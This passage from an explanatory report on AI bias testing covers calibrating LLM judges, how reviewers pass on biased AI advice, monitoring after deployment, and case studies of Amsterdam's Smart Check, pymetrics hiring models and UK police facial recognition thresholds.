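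Reading the flagged summaries at two minutes each takes 19.5 hours, compared with 333 hours for all 10,000. But the reviewers never see the 10 biased summaries that the judge missed. They will also miss some of the other 90. About 85% of the flags are false alarms, so reviewers may get used to dismissing them. If they recognise 80% of the biased summaries they read, they stop 72, and 28 of the original 100 get through.

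Checking a small random sample of the unflagged summaries won't find many of the biased ones the judge missed. A sample of 500 from the 9,415 unflagged summaries would contain 0.53 biased ones on average, with a 58% chance of containing none and a 33% chance of containing exactly one. Even if the reviewers found none, more than 50 of the unflagged summaries could still be biased.

The judge's mistakes may also have a pattern. It might catch every direct comment about age but miss phrases such as "would suit a slower pace". Reviewers who see only flagged summaries would never learn about that weakness. The vendor can look for such gaps by writing biased summaries of different kinds and running them through the judge. It can also have people read unflagged summaries that scored just below the judge's threshold. These searches are good at finding faults, but the vendor can estimate how many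 biased summaries remain only from the random sample.

### Faults of model judges

Nearly every tester in AI Verify Foundation's pilot used a model judge, usually with human checks. How well these judges detect bias varies greatly between studies. *CoBia* (2025) had four people label 300 outputs each and compared their labels with those of the judge Granite. The average Cohen's kappa was 0.10, barely better than chance. When people followed the written instructions for a different judge, they agreed moderately with each other (Fleiss' kappa, a version for several raters, was 0.54) and more closely with that judge. Part of the disagreement was therefore about what counts as bias. The company has to settle that before it can say whether a judge is accurate.

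A judge can also be good at one question and poor at another. *From Individuals to Interactions* (2025) compared two judges with the majority view of four people on 100 stories. The judges matched the majority in up to 86% of cases on which character had the higher status, but in only about 69% on who the main character was. In *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025), judge and human scores for bias rose and fell together, but the human scores covered a narrower range. A company could use such a judge to rank outputs for review, but shouldn't assume that a 4 from the judge is equivalent to a 4 from a person.

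Irrelevant features can also sway a judge. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) tested for 12 kinds of bias, including bias related to answer length, and found that even strong judges were susceptible to several. Older applicants tend to have longer careers and therefore longer summaries, so a judge that scores long texts lower could create a false age gap by marking these summaries down for their length.

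Some researchers ask an LLM judge to answer as a member of a particular group would. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that this had little effect on average because it moved the judge closer to some groups' opinions and further from others', especially those of minority groups. Telling a judge to answer "as a 60-year-old woman" therefore can't replace asking women of that age.

### Calibrating a judge against people

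To calibrate a judge, the company has people label a sample of the same outputs and measures two rates. Sensitivity is the share of biased outputs that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of unbiased outputs that it passes. In the worked example they are 90% and 95%. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from 1978 to correct the judge's raw result:

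true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The judge flagged 5.85% of the summaries, so the corrected rate is

(0.0585 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.0085 / 0.85 = 1%

Without the correction, the vendor would have reported almost six times as much bias as there was.

The corrected estimate depends on how accurately the judge's error rates are measured. If the judge wrongly flagged 6% of unbiased summaries instead of 5%, the same raw result would imply that almost none were biased. If people had labelled 100 biased and 100 unbiased summaries to measure those error rates, the 95% confidence interval that Lee and colleagues recommend for the share of biased summaries would run from 0 to about 5%. With 2,000 unbiased summaries instead of 100, its upper end would fall to about 2%. When bias is rare, false alarms cause most of the uncertainty, so most of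 the labelling should go into unbiased cases. Lee and colleagues suggest starting with about ten cases of each kind and using the early error rates to decide how to divide the rest.

Comparing groups requires calibrating the judge separately for each one. Suppose 3% of summaries about older applicants and 2% of those about younger applicants are biased. The judge never flags an unbiased summary, but it catches only half of the biased summaries about older applicants and 90% of those about younger applicants. It therefore flags 1.5% of the older group's summaries and 1.8% of the younger group's, which makes the older group appear to face less bias than the younger group when it actually faces more.

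*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) found a reversal of this kind when comparing two models' answers to biology questions. Applying one set of error rates to both models made the better one look worse, with high apparent confidence. The same arithmetic applies to groups of people, though Fiedler didn't test them. He recommends reporting sensitivity + specificity − 1 for each side of a comparison. A value near 0 means the judge can barely distinguish good answers from bad ones, and a clear difference between the two values means the two sides can't share a calibration.

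High agreement with people can also be misleading. In *Beyond Demographic Discrimination* (2026), a judge agreed with human labels on 98.8% of 720 answers. But one author, who knew the study's hypotheses, supplied all the labels, so the paper recommends replication with several independent annotators. The judge also gave the rarest label, "marginalized", to 5 of the 647 answers that didn't deserve it. That error rate is low, but if only 1% of 10,000 answers deserved the label, it would produce about 77 false alarms alongside 100 correct ones.

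The company should also run the judge twice on the same outputs. *Redirected, Not Removed* (2026) did this with 200 answers at a temperature of 0, where results should vary least, and 12 of the judge's stereotype labels changed. A gap between groups that is no larger than this variation may come from the judge.

The labels should come from at least two people who don't know the judge's verdicts or which result the vendor hopes for. The company should repeat the calibration whenever the judge's model or instructions change. If possible, the judge and the assistant should come from different model families. PwC's Leigh Bates warns in the Foundation's report that a judge may favour a related model, although PwC had not observed this in its own tests.

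### How professionals used fair and discriminatory advice

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, ran one of the largest experiments on whether reviewers correct biased advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*). The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and decide how much of a loan to repay. They then trained programs to predict who would do well. The "fair" programs ignored sex and nationality, while the "generic" ones used both and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

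In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well an applicant they had chosen performed. 460 had no AI advice, 474 had advice from a fair program and 477 had advice from a generic one. The researchers told them which kind they had, and warned those with the generic program that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

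The JRC's summaries give different impressions of how often the professionals took the AI's advice. EU Policy Lab's *Fair decision-making* (2024) says they "largely ignored AI advice", while its *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) stresses that they were equally likely to follow a fair or an unfair system. The full report supports both statements. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose the higher-rated applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The rate was about the same for the fair and unfair systems.

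Weak advice still changed who got chosen. Without AI, a woman had about a 54% chance of selection against an otherwise identical man. Fair advice removed this advantage. The team's conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, reports that discriminatory advice turned it into discrimination against women. However, the detailed analysis in the full report found this reversal only among male professionals, so it may not apply to everyone. The discriminatory advice also made the professionals less likely to choose Italians, while the fair advice did not change German professionals' bias against Italians.

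The warning about discrimination seems to have had little effect. Professionals who used the discriminatory program rated it as fair as the others rated theirs. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A company therefore can't find out by asking its reviewers whether they judge independently of the AI.

An important limit of the experiment is that the professionals had to predict applicants' arithmetic performance or loan repayment from only a few facts, such as age, income and an interview score. Without AI, they did no better than random choice. Following the AI would have earned them more, though training it on the same applicants probably exaggerated its advantage. Recruiters reading full CVs have better grounds for correcting a recommendation, so they might do better.

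### How far people copied a biased recommendation

Reviewers followed advice much more closely in an experiment at the University of Washington. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, recruited 528 people online and analysed 1,526 hiring scenarios. Participants had four minutes per scenario to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two white men and two Asian, Black or Hispanic men were equally qualified, and the fifth candidate lacked the qualifications. The researchers invented the AI recommendations so they could control the bias. They based the moderate bias on the behaviour of three real language models. In the severe condition, the AI recommended only white candidates or only candidates from the other group.

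The table shows the results for well-paid jobs, such as nurse practitioner and construction manager.

| AI recommendations | Share favouring white candidates | Chance that a participant chose mostly white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severely biased towards white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
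| Severely biased against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-paid jobs, severe bias moved the chance to 85% in one direction and 14% in the other. Bias also affected participants who called the recommendations unimportant. When it severely favoured white men for well-paid jobs, or other men for low-paid ones, their choices moved by only 4 percentage points on average. When it went against these stereotypes, their choices moved by 49 points. They may have recognised and discounted a familiar prejudice but missed an unfamiliar one.

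These results suggest automation bias, but they don't quite demonstrate it. The four qualified candidates were equally good, so participants had no evidence against the AI's advice and could use it to break a tie. The AI never recommended the unqualified candidate, and the researchers excluded the 345 of 2,300 trials in which someone chose him. The experiment therefore shows that reviewers can pass on an AI's bias when candidates are similar, but not how often they would accept a worse candidate because the AI recommended him. Most participants were also not professional recruiters, and all the candidates were men.

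Differences between the experiments probably explain much of why people followed the advice more closely in one than in the other. The JRC's professionals compared applicants who differed in several ways, while the Washington participants had under a minute for each CV and little to distinguish the best four. Biased advice influenced decisions in both experiments, so a company can't assume that a recruiter's final decision removes the assistant's bias.

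### Where people or advice reduced bias

Some evidence is more encouraging. Wilson and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten and Sach, in which people relied less on an AI that favoured German or Turkish candidates once they noticed the bias. Gaudeul and colleagues describe a similar result from Jussupow and others, but only among evaluators who were aware of gender stereotypes in society. Recognising bias in particular recommendations may help reviewers more than a general warning, which doesn't identify the ones to reject.

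Training may also help, but the best-known figure is weaker evidence than it seems. The University of Washington announced that bias fell by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people link groups with ideas. Wilson and colleagues found that taking the test first changed how job status affected participants' choices, but no comparison between specific conditions was statistically significant. The 13% figure is a reason to try such training and measure its effect.

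AI advice can also reduce human bias. Gaudeul and colleagues cite two field experiments on recruitment in technology by Avery, Leibbrandt and Vecci, in which AI helped narrow the gender gap. Evaluators revised their beliefs about candidates, and the expectation of fairer treatment motivated more women to apply. Fair advice also removed a gender gap in the JRC experiment. Improving the AI may therefore do more to make decisions fair than adding another person to check a biased AI.

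### Testing the reviewers

The company can test its reviewers by mixing seeded cases, which are invented applications with known faults, into their ordinary work. Some should contain an obvious fault, such as a remark about an applicant's age. In others, the assistant's score should be too low for the applicant's qualifications, as judged by independent assessors. The company should tell reviewers that it uses seeded cases, but not which ones they are. It should also make sure no invented applicant takes a real person's interview place.

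The test also needs correct recommendations. Suppose reviewer A corrects 30 of 40 seeded errors and wrongly overturns 8 of 160 correct recommendations, while reviewer B corrects 36 errors but overturns 80 correct recommendations. B catches more errors, but mostly because she rejects so many recommendations. Fiedler's measure of a judge also applies to people. It subtracts the share of correct recommendations overturned from the share of errors corrected, which gives 0.75 − 0.05 = 0.70 for A and 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40 for B.

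For some cases, reviewers should record one decision before they see the assistant's advice and a final decision afterward. Comparing the two shows whether the advice improved their judgment or replaced it. Imagine 60 cases in which a reviewer's first decision was right and the advice was wrong. She follows the advice in 24 of them, or 40%, but she does so in 18 of the 30 cases where it harms an older applicant and only 6 of the 30 where it harms a younger one. The overall rate doesn't show her tendency to accept bad advice when it matches her preference for younger applicants. The company should also count the cases in which correct advice fixed her mistakes, or it may discourage her from using advice that helps.

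Writing down a decision first may make people more reluctant to change it, so if reviewers normally see the score straight away, the company should test them that way too. It can randomly assign the same seeded CVs to review with no advice, fair advice or advice that favours one age group. Different reviewers should see the younger and older versions of each CV, since a reviewer who saw both would notice the repetition.

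In live work, the company should compare override rates by group and by direction. For example, reviewers might overturn the assistant's rejections of 12 out of 60 younger applicants but only 4 out of 60 older ones. This could mean that the reviewers favour younger people, or that the assistant wrongly rejected more of them. The company can use seeded cases to tell these explanations apart because it controls how many errors affect each group. The company should also check accepted applicants, since reviewers can create a gap by overturning good scores.

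The time spent on each case helps explain the results. If a reviewer approves 50 four-page CVs in ten minutes, she can't have read them. Spending longer doesn't prove that she was careful, so the company should compare her time per case with her accuracy on seeded cases. The test should run under a normal workload, including at the end of a shift, because a reviewer who spots every fault in a quiet training room may miss faults when 80 applications are waiting.

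Reviewers also need the authority to reject a recommendation. In interviews after the JRC experiment, professionals put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI. The logistics company can record how often managers reverse an override. It can also record whether rejecting a score takes a form and a manager's signature while accepting it takes one click. If rejecting a score takes more work, the override rate may be low only because reviewers want to avoid that work.

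Finally, the company should compare the assistant alone, reviewers alone and reviewers with the assistant on the same set of cases. If the age gap is six points for the assistant alone and seven after review, the reviewers have widened it, even if they corrected many individual mistakes. The test needs enough reviewers as well as enough cases, because one person's decisions aren't independent of each other.

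### Auditing decisions afterwards

Auditors work from final decisions, so they can find gaps that arose after the assistant produced its scores. They should take a random sample that includes rejected applicants, accepted recommendations and cases that no judge flagged. If they look only at overrides, they will miss every biased recommendation that a reviewer accepted.

The auditors should assess each application before they see the assistant's score or the reviewer's decision, since both could influence them. They can then compare outcomes for applicants they rated equally. Suppose they rate 80 younger and 80 older applicants as suitable, and find that 60 of the younger ones got interviews but only 44 of the older ones did. They can use the stored scores to check how much of this gap existed before review. If the assistant had recommended 58 people in each group, most of the gap came from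 the recruiters.

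## Testing during a pilot and after release

In January, the logistics company's repaired assistant passes all its tests and goes live. By September, older applicants are again getting fewer interviews than equally qualified younger ones. The January tests may have been sound, but they covered only one version of the assistant, one cut-off and one kind of applicant, all of which can change. IMDA's Starter Kit is mainly about testing before release, but it describes monitoring afterwards as essential.

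### How a system that passed its tests becomes biased

New applicants may differ from those in the tests. If the company starts recruiting through an agency for migrant workers, the assistant will score many CVs that list foreign schools and employers, which the test sample barely included. The format of the data can change too. Schelter and Stoyanovich describe a medical model that combines records from several providers. If one provider changes its format or introduces an error, predictions may get worse for that provider's patients. Similarly, a new form at the migrant agency could open an ethnic gap even if the assistant stays the same.

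Raising the cut-off after testing can lower the ratio of the groups' selection rates, even if the scores don't change. Suppose younger applicants' scores average 70 and older applicants' average 68, and both groups' scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10. At a cut-off of 60, 84% of younger applicants and 79% of older applicants pass, a selection-rate ratio of 0.94. If a manager raises the cut-off to 80 because there are too many applications, 15.9% and 11.5% pass, and the ratio falls to 0.73. Using the scores for a new purpose, such as setting starting salaries, departs even further from what the company tested.

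The vendor can also replace the model behind the assistant without changing the product's name or interface, and test results for the old model don't apply to the new one.

Feedback loops are slower and harder to notice. Suppose the assistant at first recommends both age groups at equal rates, and recruiters invite every younger applicant it recommends but only nine in ten of the older ones. The vendor repeatedly retrains the assistant to reproduce the recruiters' latest invitations, and recruiters still reject one in ten of the older applicants it recommends. The older group's invitation rate starts at 90% of the younger group's, then falls to 81% after one retraining and 73% after two. Each drop is modest compared with the previous version, so the company should also compare every version with the first.

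### Amsterdam's welfare model

Amsterdam ran one of the best-documented trials of a high-stakes model, a welfare fraud algorithm called Smart Check. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the model. The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports published the analysis in 2025, working with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants and find problems in a higher share of those it investigated. It also wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and do better than the city's caseworkers.

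Smart Check gave each application a risk score based on 15 features, none of which stated a protected characteristic such as sex or ethnicity. Applications scoring above 0.56 went to an investigator, who could request bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. The model was trained on past investigations, in which over half the cases were labelled as worth investigating, whereas caseworkers ordinarily flagged about 7% of people. The city admitted that the labels were open to interpretation.

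The city chose to equalise what it called the false positive share:

false positive share = (people wrongly flagged) / (everyone in the group)

It reasoned that the burden of needless investigations should fall evenly on all groups. The first version of the model failed this test, as the figures for Dutch and non-Dutch citizens show.

| First version of Smart Check | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
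| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who should not have been | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model disadvantaged Dutch applicants, because flags on them were more often wrong. By the city's measure, non-Dutch applicants were about 30% more likely than Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

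The city learned this by running the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022 and having experts reinvestigate the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The caseworkers' own process was also biased, but differently. They wrongly investigated women more often than men, and people with a non-Dutch nationality somewhat less often than people with only Dutch nationality.

The city reweighted the training data to correct the model. It gave more weight to applicants of Western nationality and less to those of non-Western nationality among cases worth investigating, and did the reverse among the other cases. This weakened the link the model could learn between nationality and suspicion. The false positive shares of the two groups became almost equal on the trial data. However, the model had already been more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents, and that gap grew.

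From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias reversed, and the model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men. It also led to more investigations, but the share that found a problem barely changed. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project. According to the Pulitzer Center, the city had spent a vast amount of time and money on it.

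The model flagged too many people because half the cases in its training data were suspicious, while few of the real ones were. A higher threshold would have fixed that. Nobody has explained the reversal. The model's weights were fitted to the old investigations, and the new applicants may have differed from the people in them. Chance may also have played a part, but the published analysis gives no confidence intervals to help judge this. In an imaginary pilot with 500 men and 500 women, wrong-flag rates of 18% and 22% would produce the same 22% relative difference, but the 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from −1 to 9 percentage points.

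The city was right to stop, and it found out in three months what its earlier trial had missed. But the model had completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could not tell whether the caseworkers would have treated the same applicants more fairly.

### One vendor and 156 employers

Many employers can also rely on a single vendor. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million real applications from 3.4 million people for 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. One vendor, pymetrics, screened all of them. Applicants played online games designed to measure traits such as risk-taking and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. For the average position,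 the models recommended 58% of applicants, and employers typically rejected the rest.

With all positions pooled, the models recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic, 53.3% of Asian and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest ratio, 52.5/58.3 = 0.90, passes the four-fifths rule. The researchers then examined each position with enough applicants who had stated their race, and counted adverse impact only where the ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Of 772 positions, 10.6% had an adverse impact on Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, the figures were 5.3% of 883 positions and 14.7% of applications. (The team's summary, Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), describes the 25.9%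 and 14.7% as shares of applicants, but they are shares of applications.) If the models had recommended Black and Asian applicants for the affected positions at the rate of the most favoured group, they would have recommended about 40,800 more applications.

Pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from every model before release, but the gaps still appeared. The study doesn't establish why, though the people who applied for a position may have differed from those on whom pymetrics had checked the model. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the official guidance for New York's audit law lets a vendor pool data from several employers. An audit that follows this guidance could therefore miss such gaps, so the logistics company should ask its vendor for separate results for each vacancy.

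The study also measured how often people were rejected by every position they applied to. Of those who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If every position had independently rejected 41.8% of applicants, the average rate, only 3% of those who applied to four would have been rejected all four times. The observed figure also exceeded the researchers' more careful baseline, which used each position's actual rejection rate. One reason is that pymetrics reused a person's game results for 330 days. In addition, 42 models served positions at more than one company.

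For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American firms. The rate at which applicants were rejected by every firm they applied to matched the baseline. This comparison is limited because the earlier researchers had designed the résumés to be about equally appealing, so few candidates were weak enough for every firm to reject. Real applicants vary in quality, which the team could not measure, so some of the excess rejections among them may be of people who suited none of the jobs they applied for.

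A simulation gives a partial answer. When 495 of the models scored 939 of the applicants, each applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 models. But people don't apply for every job. If they applied more widely within related positions, they would need 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with 10 if the decisions were independent.

### Police facial recognition and the choice of threshold

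British police use software made by Cognitec to compare photographs of unknown suspects, often from CCTV, with about 19 million custody photographs. They run about 25,000 searches a month, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). The software gives each comparison a similarity score, and the operator can set a threshold below which it returns nothing.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (December 2025) tested the software with photographs of 401 volunteers and a database of about 180,000 images. The person was in the database in 3,513 searches and absent from it in another 3,914, where any match was false.

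| Threshold | Person found, if in the database | False matches, white | False matches, Asian | False matches, Black | False matches, Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 0.04% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
| 0.75 | 99.5% | 2.4% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 11.6% | 43.7% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

Lowering the threshold from 0.80 to 0.70 reduced the ratio between the false match rates for Black and white women but widened the difference. At 0.80, the rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.1% for white women, which is about 100 times as high and a gap of about 10 percentage points. At 0.70, the rate for Black women was less than five times as high, but the gap was 57 points. The test included only 60 Black women, so the 9.9% has a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%. Their false match rate at 0.90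 was zero, but if all the photographs of one woman tend to succeed or fail together, that result is still compatible with a true rate of almost 5%.

Raising the threshold also shifts the inequality to missed matches. At 0.90, the software found 97.9% of the Asian volunteers who were in the database, 91.3% of the white ones and 86.9% of the Black ones.

A false match harms the person whose custody photograph comes up, who is usually from the same group as the person police are looking for. Who is harmed therefore depends on the mix of searches as well as the software. The laboratory recalculated its results as if searches followed British arrest figures, in which Black women account for about 1% of arrests among the six groups tested and white men 69%. At a threshold of 0.70, Black women would then be 9% of the top-ranked false candidates and white men 29%. With equal numbers of searches from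 each group, Black women would be 37%. A police force that starts using the tool for a different kind of crime could change which groups are harmed by its errors, even if the settings stay the same.

In *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, Wilding and Boffey report that police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024 and ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. The chiefs reversed the order the following month, after forces complained that they were getting fewer leads. According to internal documents, the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%.

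That fall doesn't show how many useful leads police lost, because the missing matches included false ones. In the laboratory's test, raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.90 reduced correct matches by only about 7 percentage points, but the test photographs were clearer than much CCTV. Police could have estimated how many useful leads they would lose by following up a random sample of the matches that the higher threshold would have removed.

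The authorities refused to tell the journalists which threshold is now in use. The Home Office says the software finds the right person in over 99% of searches at the police setting. In the laboratory's test, the software achieved this only at thresholds of about 0.80 or below, where false match rates differ sharply between groups, so police are probably using a threshold in that range.

The Home Office says in its defence that trained staff check every match. In November 2026 the police inspectorate found that some investigators did not know a match was intelligence rather than evidence. It also found that the algorithm still wrongly flags people from ethnic minorities more often. Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026) reports both findings, citing the Guardian.

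### Shadow runs and limited pilots

In a shadow run, the system scores real cases but nobody acts on the scores. The logistics company could have recruiters decide as usual for three months while the assistant scores the same applicants without showing recruiters the results. The company can then compare the recruiters' decisions with the assistant's scores. However, it pays for scores it doesn't act on, and it doesn't learn how recruiters will respond to them.

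A limited pilot provides that missing information. The company might use the assistant for one type of vacancy and randomly send half the applications through the old process, which keeps the comparison that Amsterdam lost. During the pilot, a second recruiter who hasn't seen the score should read every rejected application, so that as few people as possible miss an interview because of a fault.

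Tests at both stages need enough cases to detect a gap. If 500 people apply in three months, 150 of them over 45, and selection rates are 40% for the older group and 50% for the others, the gap is 10 points, with a 95% interval from about 1 to 19. A shadow run of this length could easily miss a gap of 5 points. Extending it to a year would halve the width of the interval but delay the results.

### What to watch once the system is live

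The company should calculate outcomes by group every month or quarter, with uncertainty intervals, for each vacancy with enough applicants and for all vacancies together. If each monthly check has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95^12 = 46%. A single alarm is therefore a reason to investigate rather than to shut the system down.

Rerunning a fixed set of paired CVs is a quicker check. Because the pairs never change, any new gap in their scores must come from the assistant. If the gap within the pairs stays the same while the gap between real applicants grows, the company should look at who is applying, what data it receives and what its recruiters are doing.

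Complaints reveal faults that nobody thought to test for, but the number of complaints is a poor measure of harm. For example, a job applicant rarely knows that a similar person of another age got an interview. According to Wilding and Boffey, British police forces had reported no wrongful arrests from the database searches by November 2025, but nobody knew how many people they had questioned after a false match.

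Successful appeals are more informative. If 12 of 40 older applicants win their appeals and only 4 of 40 younger ones do, the assistant may be wrongly rejecting older applicants more often. Or older people may appeal only when they have a strong case, so the company should also check a random sample of rejections that nobody appealed.

It can do this only if it keeps logs. For each case, the log should contain the full text sent to the model, the model version, the cut-off, the score, and the recruiter's decision. A log that leaves out group membership is much less useful. *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, published on the British government's website, lists thresholds, alerts and wrong alerts for each deployment. In three days at the port of Holyhead, one camera saw 2,038 faces at a threshold of 0.64 and produced no alerts. If there had been wrong alerts, readers could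 not have learned from the columns which groups they affected.

### Comparing groups when nobody recorded them

The company often doesn't know which group each person belongs to. About 60% of the applicants in the Stanford study had no recorded race, partly because some employers didn't let pymetrics ask. Bommasani and colleagues used only the answers applicants had given. They think they undercounted the harm, since they had to leave out positions with too few answers.

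Asking applicants for their demographic data is the best way to collect it, provided that the form is voluntary, recruiters can't see the answers, and the company explains what they are for. People who decline may differ from those who answer, so as a first check, the company can compare the two groups' selection rates. If 50% of those who answer get an interview but only 35% of those who decline do, the results for the first group may not describe the second.

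Some testers guess instead. They estimate age from graduation dates, sex from first names, or ethnicity from surnames and addresses. If the mistakes are unrelated to the outcome, they shrink the gap:

measured gap = true gap × (*a* + *b* − 1)

Here *a* and *b* are the shares of the people assigned to each group who really belong to it. If a minority makes up 10% of applicants and a program classifies 90% of each group correctly, the program assigns 9% of all applicants to the minority correctly and another 9% wrongly, so *a* is 50%. For the majority, *b* is about 99%. A true gap of 10 points then appears as about 4.9 points.

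The guessing program's mistakes may also be related to who is selected. If the assistant reacts to names, it will penalise people most heavily when their names reveal their ethnicity. The guessing program identifies these same people, so it can overstate the gap for the whole group. The company can estimate both kinds of error by asking a sample of applicants for their ethnicity and comparing their answers with the guesses, separately for those selected and those rejected. A CV usually contains too little information to guess whether someone has a disability.

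Guessing sensitive information also puts privacy at risk, because it creates a record about everyone, including people who chose not to disclose that information. Some of those records will be wrong, and labelling them as estimates doesn't remove the risk if they leak.

An outside auditor can often work without individual records. Amsterdam could not legally share its applicants' data, so it ran the journalists' tests itself and gave them only totals. These covered eight demographic splits, three datasets, and the model before and after reweighting. The journalists had to trust the city's numbers, and the city failed to reproduce its own division of the data into training and test sets. Even totals can identify people when groups are small, so the company should merge or withhold totals that cover only a few people.

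### Selective labels

The company finds out how well people do the job only if it hires them. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. Live data can therefore give the precision of the assistant's recommendations but not its true positive or false positive rate.

In a hypothetical example, the assistant assesses 200 younger and 200 older applicants. It recommends 90 of the younger and 60 of the older ones, and the company gives all 150 a trial shift. Of these, 72 younger applicants (80%) and 54 older ones (90%) do well. The older group's higher success rate more likely means that the assistant applies a stricter standard to them than that it is more accurate for them. To calculate the older group's true positive rate, the company would need to know how many of the 140 rejected older applicants would have done well. From the live data alone, the rate could be anywhere from 28%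 (54/194), if all of them would have, to 100%, if none would have.

To narrow this range, the company can give trial shifts to a random sample of rejected applicants. If it tries 50 of the 140 and 16 do well, it can estimate that about 45 of the 140 would have done well. The true positive rate is then about 55%, with a 95% interval of roughly 46% to 67%. This requires 50 extra trial shifts for each of the two age groups. It is cheaper to have independent assessors rate the rejected applications, but their ratings are only opinions about how the applicants would perform. If applicants are assigned to recruiters at random and some recruiters are more lenient than others, the company can also look at how the extra people accepted by the lenient recruiters perform. This shows how borderline applicants do, but not how the weakest would.

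Random checks are harder to justify when being selected harms people. To measure how many problems Smart Check missed, Amsterdam would have had to examine people it had no reason to suspect. Reviewing their files without contacting them is less intrusive but may miss what a full investigation would find. The false positive share is easier to measure because it requires only the number of people wrongly flagged and the size of each group, both of which the city could learn by investigating only flagged cases.

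Selective labels also cause problems in retraining. A model trained only on people whom an earlier version selected learns nothing about the people that version rejected, so it can repeat the same mistake indefinitely. The random sample solves this problem too, so the vendor should keep those cases for the next training set and mark them as randomly chosen.

### When to retest and when to stop

Some changes should trigger a retest even if the monthly figures look fine.

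| Change | What to retest |
|---|---|
| The vendor changes the model, its compression or its instructions | The fixed CV pairs, on the old and new versions side by side |
| Someone moves the cut-off | Selection and error rates at both settings |
| The company adds a country, a type of job or a new source of applicants | A new sample of those applicants, then a shadow run |
| The vendor retrains on recent decisions | Cases that independent assessors have rated, compared with the first version |
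| A supplier of data changes its form | Missing and altered fields, counted by group |
| Similar complaints accumulate, or a gap exceeds its limit | The component tests, to find the cause |

The company can use these triggers only if it hears about the changes. Its contract should require the vendor to announce updates and keep the old version available during the retest. Regulators also need to hear about known faults. Police chiefs had known about the facial recognition bias since September 2024, but Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of it only in late November 2025. The ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) calls that disappointing.

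Refusing updates does not protect against bias. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police database ran version 5.5 of the software when 5.9 was current. Cognitec says the later versions have much less bias, a claim about its own product that would have been easy to test.

A stopping rule should state the limit, who has the authority to pause the system, and what replaces it in the meantime. Waiting until the whole confidence interval lies above the limit is too slow on its own. With a limit of 5 points and three months of data, even a measured gap of 12 points would have an interval from about 3 to 21, so the assistant would stay in use. The company could instead run the paired test within a week whenever the estimate passes 5 points, and pause the assistant if the test confirms the gap. One clear and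 serious failure, such as advice to reject someone for being pregnant, should be enough for an immediate pause.

The rule also has to cover restarting. Essex Police paused its live facial recognition after identifying possible accuracy and bias risks, and the ICO was still working with the force on them when it published *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). By contrast, the police chiefs who raised the threshold for database searches gave in to pressure from the tool's users within a month. Lifting a restriction should require new test results, and the decision should not be made by the manager whose targets depend on the system.

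### Remedies and their costs

Going back to the previous version is usually the quickest repair if the new version caused the gap and the vendor still supports the old one. Returning to human decisions takes more staff and may bring back an older bias, as the example of Amsterdam's caseworkers shows. Setting a new cut-off takes almost no work, but the company may lose good candidates or have to read many more applications.

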